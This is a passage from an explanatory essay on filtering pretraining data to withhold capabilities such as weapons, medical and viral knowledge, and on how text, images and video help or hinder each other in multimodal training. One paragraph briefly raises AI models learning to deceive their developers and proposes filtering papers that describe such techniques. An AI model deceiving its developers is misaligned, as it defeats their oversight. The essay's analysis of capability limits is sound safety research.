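The more useful lesson from Chen and colleagues may be that a filter can do well on artificial test documents and still fail on real training data. One of their classifiers did best on test documents written by a language model. When they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than an unfiltered one. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer could easily choose a poor filter this way without noticing,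 since the only sure way to find out is to train the model and test it.

Filtering also works on some targets and not on others. Other researchers had removed toxic writing from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because insulting someone requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn how from all sorts of text, while a fact about a virus appears in few documents. This is a guess, though a sensible one. It is discouraging for anyone worried about loss of control, because deception, like insulting people, can be learned from many kinds of text, including novels, histories and negotiation manuals. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI might deceive its developers, which could remove specific techniques, but they haven't tried it.

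It is unclear how widely companies do any of this. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for the open-weight model it released in 2025, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who came up with the idea for the *Deep Ignorance* project, told Fortune that the companies could certainly afford such work but are "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining.

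### Filtering token by token

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. A newspaper article about a war may have two sentences on an outbreak of disease, and the filter has to keep those sentences or remove the whole article. Models can learn from fragments of that size. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on English web pages, but it picked up basic French from the little that some pages quoted.

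This example comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They filter individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology, the subject closest to it.

They first needed labels for single tokens, which are rare. To get them, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers down into features that often correspond to recognizable topics. They labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens with some medical activation, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this on the whole training set would have taken far too much compute, so they labeled a sample, trained a small classifier to imitate the labels, and ran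 the classifier on everything.

Once the classifier has found a medical token, developers can mask its loss or remove it. With loss masking, the token stays in the model's context, but training never rewards the model for predicting it. This keeps sentences readable, though the model may still learn some medicine from the context. Removal masks the loss too, but also replaces the token with a blank marker so that it never reaches the model. This is safer, but it leaves holes in the text.

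Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights this way. They express the damage as a slowdown, which is how many times more computing the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 when they removed tokens and about 30 when they removed whole documents. Larger models had larger slowdowns under both methods.

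The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The models trained with token filtering answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and some of their answers made no sense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, but not in other sciences, the humanities, or following everyday instructions.

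A 7,000-fold slowdown is very large, but it measures how well a model predicts medical text, which masking and removal directly interfere with. The exam results are a fairer measure, but they can't fall below chance however good the filter is. The models were also small. Rathi and Radford used medicine because models of this size are too weak to have measurable dangerous skills, even without filtering.

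Their results on retraining are less comforting than the slowdown. Restoring the largest model's grasp of medical text took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after a standard method for suppressing knowledge in a finished model. As the models grew, filtering set them back further relative to their unfiltered counterparts, but restoring the knowledge took a smaller share of the computing used in the original training. If both trends continued up to the size of today's leading models, filtering would still slow down somebody with little data and computing, but would hardly slow down a well-funded laboratory.

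In these experiments, a model didn't have to know about a danger to refuse to help with it, contrary to a common objection to filtering. When the researchers trained the models to decline health questions, the ones trained with token removal declined about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered questions on other subjects. Recognizing that a text is unfamiliar seems to be enough for a model to learn to refuse. But the same models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could hardly train them to refuse one and answer the other.

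### Genomes without human viruses

Biologists have applied the same idea to models trained on DNA. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has up to 40 billion weights and was trained on roughly nine trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of living things. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model then predicted the DNA of those viruses badly, and its predictions of how mutations would affect the proteins of human viruses were close to random. It could still predict which mutations in human genes are harmful. It is hard to say how much the exclusion weakened its other abilities without a version trained on unfiltered data for comparison.

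This exclusion seems easier to undo than exclusions in text. Later in 2025, James Black and colleagues gave Evo 2 further training on human viruses and found that the model recovered part of the missing ability. The improvement carried over to a virus they had kept out of the new training, though the model's predictions for that virus were only slightly better than chance. Boyi Wei and colleagues reported that the original Evo 2's internal numbers already contained some information about the viruses left out of its training.

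A plausible reason is that viruses use their hosts' machinery to build proteins, so their genes use the same code, and their proteins fold according to the same physics as other proteins. A model that has learned those regularities from bacteria and mammals has therefore learned something about viruses. With text, a sentence about one virus is little help in guessing an unrelated fact about another. Leaving a subject out of training is less effective the more that subject follows from general rules.

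### A model that stops in 1930

Each of these filters removes one subject and leaves the rest of modern knowledge in the training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) went further in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a language model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The training data therefore lacks dozens of modern subjects, including electronic computing, molecular biology and nuclear weapons. For comparison, they trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and the same amount of computing.

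The twin did better on standard tests. Some of the questions are unfair to a model whose training text ends in 1930, and leaving those out roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly in basic language understanding and work with numbers.

At least part of the remaining gap comes from scanning errors rather than missing subject matter. All of talkie's training text had to be converted from paper, and the software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes with old print. A passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* came out with "J)ecause" for "Because" and stray symbols in the middle of words. In separate trials, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from such scans as from the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. The twin didn't have this problem, so the comparison probably overstates the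 effect of leaving out a century's knowledge.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, outside researchers Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested talkie, their own historical model TypewriterLM, and two modern models on ARC and HellaSwag. ARC is a set of school science questions in an easy and a hard version, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

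| Model | Latest training text | Weights (billions) | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie scores slightly higher than GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and much lower than Qwen3-4B. But Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than a hundred times as much text, so the table is weak evidence of how much the cutoff date matters. It still shows that a model can answer many school science questions without having read anything from the last 95 years.

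Programming is the most telling test, because nobody had written code in any computer language before 1931. Levine and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts at every exercise, and counted an exercise as solved if any attempt worked. Models trained on old text did far worse than their web-trained counterparts, whose training data included plenty of code, but they solved some exercises, and larger ones solved more.

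All the correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. For the best one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the exercise was to write the decoder. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but in 100 attempts, a model that copies the example with small changes will sometimes get the right character by luck. The share of attempts in which talkie chose the minus sign would be better evidence than a single success.

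The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) drew a harsher conclusion in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*. A clever person from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem, Sloan writes, but talkie "can't, not really". The person would have months and a textbook, though, while talkie can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, according to xiaoningwang's *talkie-web-13b-base-hf*, a converted copy of the twin. The examples and the exercise must together fit in that space, which is around three pages of text.

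In a follow-up in May, a developer who goes by ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie and its web-trained twin on 100,000 records of a software agent working through programming tasks step by step. Both were then tested on 446 real faults in open-source software, taken from a widely used test called SWE-bench Verified. *talkie-1930-coder* reports that the 1930 model fixed 4.48% of them on average, and *talkie-web-coder* reports 5.75% for the web-trained model. The 1930 model's two best runs out of five fixed 23 faults each, the same number as the web-trained model's two worst runs out of three.

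Both scores are very low by current standards, and a difference between two models can be hard to see when neither gets much right. Even so, it is striking that a model whose pretraining data ended before the first electronic computer was almost as ready to learn programming as one pretrained on a great deal of code. The main thing it had lacked was examples. A developer who wants to keep a subject out therefore has to filter it from every later stage of training as well, because fine-tuning on the subject can make up for most of what pretraining left out.

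Talkie also shows how hard it is to keep a subject out of training data. A date is about the clearest boundary a filter could have, since most books have one printed in them, and it is much clearer than the boundary of "virology" or "cyberattack". Yet talkie, whose cutoff is the end of 1930, picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text gets in through new introductions and footnotes in old books, and through wrong dates in library catalogs. Luo and colleagues went further and stripped out library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and they still describe complete removal as difficult.

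Talkie's gaps have not made it weak in general, but it does not match modern systems at writing long passages. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found it weak at filling in missing passages and not especially strong at free writing, where it still beat the other open-weight models and GPT-4o. Talkie should have an advantage on this subject. Its makers' choice of training method may be partly responsible, since the chat version had little chat data to learn from.

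### Missing facts and the ability to learn from a prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of a model fairly well, but it does much less to stop the model from using facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial for one with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Suppression methods applied after training stopped models from using the summary, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the summary.

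Learning a whole skill from a prompt is harder than looking up an answer in one. Talkie barely managed it with Python, but it is a small model by present standards. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a prompt containing a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Kalamang is almost absent from the web, so it was in effect left out of training. Gemini then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the book's benefit to models on this task came from its example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. That makes the achievement less like studying a textbook, but it is still a usable skill in a subject that the training data hardly covered.

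Could a developer also withhold the ability to learn from examples in the prompt? In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind investigated where this ability comes from by training networks on sequences of labeled handwritten characters. When the same characters tended to appear in clusters, as words do in a chapter about one topic, the networks learned to get a new character's label from the examples in the sequence. When the characters were spread evenly, the networks memorized fixed labels and couldn't handle new characters. Practically all natural text has this clustering, whatever its subject, so removing virology doesn't change it, and neither did removing everything after 1930. A developer who got rid of the clustering would probably produce a model that couldn't follow a conversation, since that also requires using what came earlier in the prompt.

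O'Brien and colleagues note that when a model can find dangerous material with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model may not add much. This argument is reasonable for a single fact, but it is less reassuring when the model can read forty papers in a minute and tell the user which one applies.

They also see an advantage in the same weakness. A company that runs a filtered model on its own computers could keep the missing material in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts, such as registered biologists. Everyone else would get a model that knows little about the subject. This works only if the company controls what goes into the prompt, which it can't do once it publishes the weights.

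## Do text, images and video help or hinder each other when trained together?

Developers could also restrict models by modality, training a language model only on text and an image model only on images. How much capability each model would lose depends on how training on one modality affects performance in another. When one network is trained on two modalities, each can improve performance in the other, which researchers call synergy, or worsen it by using up shared capacity, which they call competition.

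### How one network learns from several kinds of data

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, so to use one network for both text and pictures, developers turn the pictures into sequences too. They cut each picture into a grid of patches and feed the patches to the network row by row. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, becomes 256 tokens. A video becomes a series of pictures, often only one per second of video, with special markers where each picture begins and ends.

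Predicting the next token is harder with image patches than with text. A language model predicts each token from a fixed list, but there is no such list for patches because hardly any two patches of a photograph are identical. One solution is to train a separate network beforehand to replace each patch with the closest of several thousand standard codes. The main network then predicts the next code just as it predicts the next word. Developers can turn speech into codes in the same way, at around 50 codes per second of audio.

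The other common solution is denoising. Software mixes the numbers that describe a picture, $z_0$, with random noise, $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0$$

Here $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At 0.8 the mixture is four parts picture to one part noise, and at 0 it is all noise. The network receives the mixture and predicts $z_0 - \epsilon$, the change that would turn the noise into the picture. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and takes perhaps 25 small steps, each in the direction it predicts.

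A network that learns text by next-token prediction and images by denoising has two losses, and training minimizes a weighted sum of them, such as $L_{\text{text}} + 3L_{\text{image}}$. Adjusting a parameter that both tasks share can lower both losses, or lower one and raise the other.

A native multimodal model trains on all its modalities from the start, whereas many other systems attach an already trained image network to an already trained language model. In 2025, Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* to find out whether native ones improve with scale as language models do. Ten times as much computing cut the loss by about 11%, almost exactly the rate reported for the text-only GPT-3, so mixing modalities didn't spoil the usual gains from scale. But the loss was averaged over captions, plain text and documents that mix text with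 pictures, so we can't tell from it whether the pictures helped with the text.

### A formula for synergy and competition

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues at Meta, 2023) was an early attempt to predict when training on different kinds of data together would help more than hinder. It reports more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech, images and molecules written as strings of symbols. The researchers converted all the data into discrete tokens, so their networks needed no denoising.

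They started from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to text models in 2022. It gives the loss of a network trained on one modality, $j$:

$$L_j = E_j + A_j\,N^{-\alpha_j} + B_j\,D_j^{-\beta_j}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D_j$ is the number of training tokens. $E_j$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since nobody can predict the next word of a novel with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from too small a network, and the third is from too little data. The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

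For a network trained on equal amounts of two modalities, $i$ and $j$, Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed this:

$$L_{i,j} = \frac{L_i + L_j}{2} - C_{i,j} + B_{i,j}\,(D_i + D_j)^{-\beta_{i,j}} + A_{i,j}\,N^{-\alpha_{i,j}}$$

The first fraction is the average loss of two separate networks, one for each modality. $C_{i,j}$ is the most that the two modalities can help each other, which should be larger when they share information, as speech and text do. The last two terms are the loss added by sharing a network, and they shrink as the network and the dataset grow. Training the modalities together gives a lower loss than training them separately when $C_{i,j}$ is larger than the sum of those two terms.

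Synergy may be less certain than the formula implies. The competition terms shrink towards zero with size while $C_{i,j}$ stays fixed, so any pair of modalities with a positive $C_{i,j}$ must reach synergy at some size. This follows from the form of the equation, and in reality a pair could keep competing at every size anyone can afford to train.

For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing into synergy would take the least compute with 28.35 billion weights and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues had fitted it to networks of at most 6.7 billion weights, so the prediction was for a network more than four times the size of any they had used. They tested it by training a network of 30 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, and it did cross into synergy. The comparison was demanding because the single network had to beat two networks of the same size that each handled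 one modality. But this was one run on one pair of modalities, and the formula averages the two losses, so it doesn't show whether speech or text gained more.

The averages also hid uneven progress during training. In one speech-and-text network with 2.7 billion parameters, perplexity on speech stayed flat for about 15,000 steps while the overall average kept improving. Larger networks had fewer of these pauses, which fits the idea that the modalities had been competing for the network's capacity.

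### Adding a trillion-token diet of pictures

By 2026, researchers were avoiding most of the competition between types of data in much smaller networks by changing the networks' design. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch with separate copies of some layers for text and images. Each token passed through about 1.5 billion weights. The baseline network learned from 520 billion tokens of web text. Others learned from the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images, or a mixture that also included recordings of movements and their results.

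Doubling the training data in this way barely changed text perplexity. The network trained on text and video did slightly better than the baseline on held-out web text, and the one trained on text and captioned images did worst. On a private collection of notes, which resembled the training text less, every mixture did a little worse than text alone. The researchers attribute the harm more to the captions than to the images, because captions are unusual prose that the network has to learn to write. When they compared three collections of captions, the ones least like ordinary web text did the most harm.

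They also compared joint training with training on one modality, using different amounts of computation. The table gives the results at $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. A mixture-of-experts network contains many small blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few of them, whereas a dense network uses all its weights for every token. FID measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, and lower is better.

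| Network | Text perplexity, joint | Text perplexity, text only | FID, joint | FID, images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 13.3 | 13.6 | 39.3 | 41.5 |
| Mixture of experts | 12.3 | 12.0 | 39.2 | 39.8 |

Joint training improved the images in both designs. Text was about 2% better in one and 2% worse in the other, so there is too little evidence to say that images help or harm text in general.

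Text and images could compete again, in another way, as networks grow. Tong and colleagues estimated how much data a dense network needs to make the best use of a given amount of computing, $C$. The ideal number of tokens grew as $C^{0.53}$ for text and $C^{0.63}$ for images. A network of one trillion weights would therefore need about 51 times as much visual data per token of text as a network of one billion. Its developer would have to train it too little on images or far too long on text. The exponents were closer in the mixture-of-experts design, at 0.59 and 0.64, which should ease the problem. Nobody has tested either estimate near a trillion weights.

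The benefits of variety were clearer in visual tasks. One experiment tested visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Networks trained on 20 billion tokens of this task and 80 billion tokens of other data beat a network trained on 100 billion tokens of the task alone, whether the other data were captioned images, unlabeled video or plain text. Some of the advantage may come from repeating one narrow format less. Even so, a developer who wanted a model only for visual question answering would have done worse by training it on nothing else.

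Mixed training also helped with navigation. Half navigation data and half general data worked better than the same total of navigation data alone, and video was the most useful addition. The network received four views from a robot's camera and a movement written as numbers in ordinary text, and had to predict the next view. To plan a route, software had the network predict where each of 120 sequences of movements would lead, then averaged the five sequences whose predicted final view looked most like the goal.

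In a further test on 200 billion tokens, a network trained with only 1% navigation data, or two billion tokens, was competitive, and larger shares added very little. The rest of the mixture, however, included videos with written descriptions of the actions in them, and the researchers used more of these when they used less navigation data. The network therefore had relatively little practice with the format of the navigation data, but plenty of practice in predicting the effects of movement.

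### Which modality helps which

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, treats visual understanding and visual generation as separate skills. Visual understanding means producing text from a picture, such as a caption or an answer. Visual generation means producing a picture, usually from a written prompt. The researchers held the data for one skill at 50 billion tokens, added up to 200 billion tokens of another kind of data, and measured how performance on the first skill changed.

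Adding text improved every visual skill they tested. The models answered questions about pictures better, followed prompts more closely and had a lower denoising loss. Tong and colleagues had earlier found a similar improvement in generation and thought it was probably because the models understood the prompts better. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the later study the loss also fell for pictures generated without a prompt.

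Visual understanding data improved generation but slightly lowered scores on language tests. Like Tong and colleagues, the researchers attribute the drop to the difference between captions and ordinary prose. Generation data did not consistently affect either language or visual understanding.

The researchers found the same patterns when they used raw pixels, so the image network in the standard setup isn't responsible for them. That network, SigLIP 2, converted each picture into numbers and had been trained on captioned images. It could have caused the patterns because even pictures without captions reached the main network through a component already shaped by language.

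They also tested the common practice of finishing a language model before adding pictures. In runs of one trillion tokens, the longer a model trained on text alone, the worse it became at visual tasks. The researchers call this "vision laziness". These models had less active image layers and attended less to the picture when answering. But models that started on pictures later also trained on fewer of them, as few as 100 billion visual tokens instead of 500 billion. In a larger test with equal amounts of visual data, starting early still gave a higher average score in visual question answering, but only 41.4 against 40.7. Most of the apparent harm from a late start may therefore have come from training on fewer pictures.

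### Removing one concept from one kind of training

The same study includes a small experiment in exact data filtering. The researchers used CLEVR, a system that generates pictures of simple objects such as cubes and spheres, to produce about a million scenes, each with captions, questions and answers. Software built each scene from a list of objects, so they knew exactly what it contained. They could remove a concept, such as yellow objects, from the generation data and leave it in the understanding data. They also did the reverse, and trained a control network with the concept removed from both sets of data.

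Knowledge of colors and shapes did not transfer between answering questions about objects and drawing them. A network that had learned to answer questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing them than the control network was, and one that had learned to draw them couldn't name the color when asked.

The results were different for spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects. A network that had learned about them through captions and questions could sometimes draw them without practice. Learning to draw them hardly helped with answering questions, apart from a slight improvement in counting. A plausible reason for the difference is that a network can build an unfamiliar arrangement out of familiar objects, but has no familiar parts from which to build an unfamiliar color. Small differences in the scores mean little, because each concept was tested with only 100 prompts or questions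 and another AI model judged the pictures.

The researchers then put the missing colors and shapes back and trained the networks for another 2,000 steps. Networks that had previously drawn a color or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than the control. Their accuracy, averaged over this retraining, was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Having answered questions about a color did not help networks learn to draw it, and having answered questions about a shape helped only a little.

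This makes it risky to rely on a test to confirm that a filter worked. Straight after the original training, a network that had drawn thousands of yellow objects scored as if it had never encountered yellow, but it had learned something that made the missing skill easier to acquire. A developer who filters captions but not the pictures themselves could similarly overlook what a model has learned about a more harmful subject.

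### Easy pictures, hard pictures and shared layers

Images helped text in one experiment and harmed it in another, and the researchers suspected that the difficulty of the images mattered. To test this, they trained networks on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images, changing only the type of image, and compared the text perplexity with that of a network trained on the text alone.

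| Images added to the text | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain colored backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Frames from video | +0.052 |
| Photographs | +0.075 |

Training on blank colored rectangles improved the model's English, while training on photographs slightly harmed it. In the reverse experiment, text made of single letters repeated a few times lowered the denoising loss on photographs more than real web text did.

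A blank rectangle contains no knowledge about the world that could help a model predict a sentence, so any benefit must come from its effect on how the model learns, perhaps as training on brackets prepares a network for grammar. The researchers interpret the results as showing that some synergy is always present, but that difficult data compete for the network's capacity, and this competition eventually outweighs the synergy. Their interpretation fits the results but doesn't explain what the synergy is.

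All these effects are small. Text perplexities in the study's longer runs are between about 15 and 19, so plain backgrounds improve perplexity by a little over 1% and photographs worsen it by less than 0.5%. The researchers also used the same random starting point for every run, so they did not measure how much the results vary by chance. A change of 0.05 could well be due to chance.

The network's design affected the results more than the pictures did. Each block of a typical language model has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The researchers gave text and images separate copies of some parts and left the others shared. To make any differences easier to detect, they trained text with plain backgrounds and images with repeated letters, which were the easiest partners in the earlier tests. The changes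 are again relative to training on one modality.

| Parts with separate copies for text and images | Change in text perplexity | Change in denoising loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Feed-forward layers, attention and final normalization | about 0 | about 0 |

When all weights were shared, training with even the most compatible type of data hurt performance. Using separate feed-forward layers for each type turned the harm into a benefit, but separating the attention as well removed most of that benefit. The last row is a useful check because two networks that share almost nothing should behave as if they were trained separately. Part of the improvement in the second row may come from the model's larger size, because a second set of feed-forward layers raises the total from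 1.5 to 2.3 billion weights, although each token still passes through only 1.5 billion of them.

Tong and colleagues found the same preference on a larger scale. In their mixture-of-experts networks, most blocks came to specialize in text or in images without anyone assigning them. The same blocks were most active when a network interpreted images and when it generated them. Shukor and colleagues had also found specialization by modality, mostly in the first and last layers.

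The networks behind the 2023 formula shared all their weights between modalities, so the competition it measured was partly a result of that design. A second set of feed-forward layers can overcome competition between modalities with less compute than an enormous increase in model size.

### Does video harm text?

The two large studies from Meta disagree about how training on video affects text. Tong and colleagues found that adding video left text perplexity unchanged or slightly better, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that it made perplexity slightly worse, by 0.052. The two studies used nearly the same network, with the same number of weights, separate feed-forward layers and the same component for converting images.

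Tong and colleagues used 520 billion tokens each of text and video, while the later study used 50 billion of each. If the penalty from sharing shrinks with more data, as assumed in the 2023 formula, a small penalty at 50 billion tokens could disappear by 520 billion. The videos also differed. The earlier study drew on YouTube and several collections of short clips, at one frame per second, while the later one took eight frames from each of a set of instructional clips.

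The two studies may also have measured slightly different things. The improvement that Tong and colleagues reported was on text like the training data, and their networks did a little worse on the less familiar notes. The later study usually averages perplexity on familiar web text and on a second collection from outside the training data. That average could get worse even if perplexity on the familiar text improved.

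Neither of the conflicting results would give a developer of language models much reason to seek out video or avoid it, because the effect is small. A change of 0.052 is around 0.3% of the perplexity. In the later study, raising the share of text in a one-trillion-token mixture from 50% to 70% lowered perplexity by 0.30, nearly six times as much.

In a newer study, *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model already trained on text. They trained it to predict the next patch in seven million YouTube clips, without any text. They then fine-tuned it on pictures with questions and answers, and did the same with a second copy that had not been trained on video.

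The copy trained on video scored 5.1 points higher on image tests and 2.9 higher on video tests. It averaged 48.9 on 14 text tests, against 48.0 for the other copy. The original language model had scored 51.4, so both copies got worse at text, mostly in mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Video seems to have reduced the damage from fine-tuning on pictures. But Hwang and colleagues warn that two fine-tuning runs from the same starting point differed by 11.7 points on one of the reasoning tests, where video appeared to add only 5.5.

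They also tried replacing the next patch with a written caption of the next frame. The image and video scores were about the same, but the text average fell to 47.4. This supports the suspicion that captions harm a language model more than the video they describe.

### What a one-modality rule would cost

A weakness of the experiments that add data to a fixed amount is that the models with more data also had more training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* avoids this in another set of runs, each using one trillion tokens in total. The researchers varied the share of text and divided the rest equally between visual understanding and generation.

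| Text | Visual data | Text perplexity | Language tests | Visual question answering | Denoising loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 19.27 | 41.9% | 32.7% | 0.298 |
| 30% | 70% | 16.73 | 45.0% | 35.0% | 0.283 |
| 50% | 50% | 15.98 | 46.6% | 37.0% | 0.280 |
| 70% | 30% | 15.68 | 47.0% | 38.1% | 0.300 |
| 90% | 10% | 15.48 | 48.1% | 35.8% | 0.289 |

A model trained on 70% text answered questions about pictures better than one trained on 10% text, even though it had only a third as much visual training data. But text perplexity got worse with every increase in the visual share.

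The denoising loss in the last column, however, shows no clear trend, so replacing pictures with text neither helped nor harmed the model's ability to predict a picture. The large gains were in tasks that involve language, so a model that only sharpens photographs might lose very little by never training on text. But most visual tasks people want done involve a request or an answer in words.

A language model seems to lose much less by training without images. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models of up to 3 billion active weights on 250 billion tokens of text, plus between zero and 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. The average score on 16 text tests was about the same however much image data the models had trained on. But models trained on images did better at a set of spatial puzzles written entirely in words,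 such as finding a way through a maze, and their lead grew with model size.

The main drawback of adding images is the extra computing. According to a formula that Wu and colleagues fitted to their results, a model trained on 30 image tokens for every 100 text tokens needs 16.9% more computing in total than a text-only model to reach the same text loss. The images alone would add 30%, so the model uses about 10% less computing on text than the text-only model does. A developer who cares only about text would still use less computing overall by leaving the images out.

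All of these networks are much smaller than the leading commercial models, and the balance between help and hindrance could change with size. The CLEVR paper suggests that a much larger network might use its ability to generate pictures as a simulator, and so reason better about physical problems. The growing lead on spatial puzzles is some evidence for this, but it comes from one narrow kind of test.

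A rule that confined every model to one modality would currently weaken image models much more than language models. Companies that trained only on text would need less computing power and lose little that these tests can detect. Image models trained without text would be noticeably worse, so their developers would have a strong reason to ask for an exemption. That exemption would allow them to train on text, the one modality that already makes a model general.

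## Is a model trained without images less capable in general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks that recognize images, expects text-only training to cost far more than these experiments suggest. LeCun argues that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, however much of it a model reads, and in March 2024, as Meta's chief AI scientist, backed this up with a calculation. A large language model of the time learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion bytes at two bytes per token. Someone reading for twelve hours a day would need about 100,000 years to get through that much text. A four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours. But each of the child's optic nerves has about a million fibers, and LeCun estimated that each fiber carries ten bytes per second, which makes 20 million bytes per second for both eyes:

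$$16{,}000\ \text{hours} \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds per hour} \times 2\times10^{7}\ \text{bytes per second} \approx 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

On these figures, a small child has taken in 50 times as much data as the language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) contrasts LeCun's position with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's suggestion that text may make other kinds of data redundant, because the parts of the world that matter to people show up in language.

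The factor of 50 depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. In later talks, LeCun assumed one byte per second for each fiber and a larger collection of text, and the two totals came out about equal, at $10^{14}$ bytes.

A more basic objection is that most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment before. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over a billion bytes on the original estimate and learns almost nothing after the first second. LeCun answers that a learner needs this redundancy, because a network that learns by prediction can only learn from data that are partly predictable. He is right, since random noise has no redundancy and a network can learn nothing from it. But a byte count is still a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because a wall or random noise produces as many bytes as a street full of people.

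If the number of bytes were decisive, training on video would already have given models general intelligence. People upload around 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so 16,000 hours arrive in about half an hour. Companies have had far more than that to train on for years. LeCun accepts this and blames the training methods, especially the attempt to predict every pixel. Children who are blind from birth are a harder case for the argument. They receive none of the visual data in the calculation, yet they still grow up to reason, plan and learn new subjects. Their example shows that general intelligence doesn't depend on pictures, but it doesn't show that text would be enough, because these children also have touch, hearing and a body to move around in.

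Some text-only models have also become very capable. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that couldn't process images, was about as good at mathematics and programming as the best OpenAI model then on sale. Most of today's leading models train on images as well as text, but they differ from older text-only models in so many other ways that comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of the images.

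### Pictures against blank padding

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, isolated that effect by training models in pairs. Both models in a pair learned from 250 billion tokens of ordinary text and 75 billion tokens of captioned pictures and web documents that mix pictures with prose. One model received the pictures, while the other received the same blank token in place of every image patch, so it read the caption "a small bird on a branch" next to a row of blanks. The two models otherwise had the same design, text, data order and training settings. The researchers trained pairs at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active weights (the weights that process any one token).

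They measured the effect on ordinary text as a relative difference in loss:

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{blank}} - L_{\text{image}}}{L_{\text{image}}}$$

The pictures had essentially no effect on how well the models predicted text. Across model sizes and amounts of computing, the difference ranged from −0.095% to +0.128%, averaging −0.006%, where a positive value means that pictures helped.

Images did help with the text that accompanied them, since a caption is easier to predict when the model can see the picture. This advantage grew from about 3.4% to 8.1% over the range of compute tested, increasing by a factor of roughly 1.8 for each tenfold increase in compute. A model gets better at using images as it grows, but that doesn't make it better at reading text without images, such as a contract.

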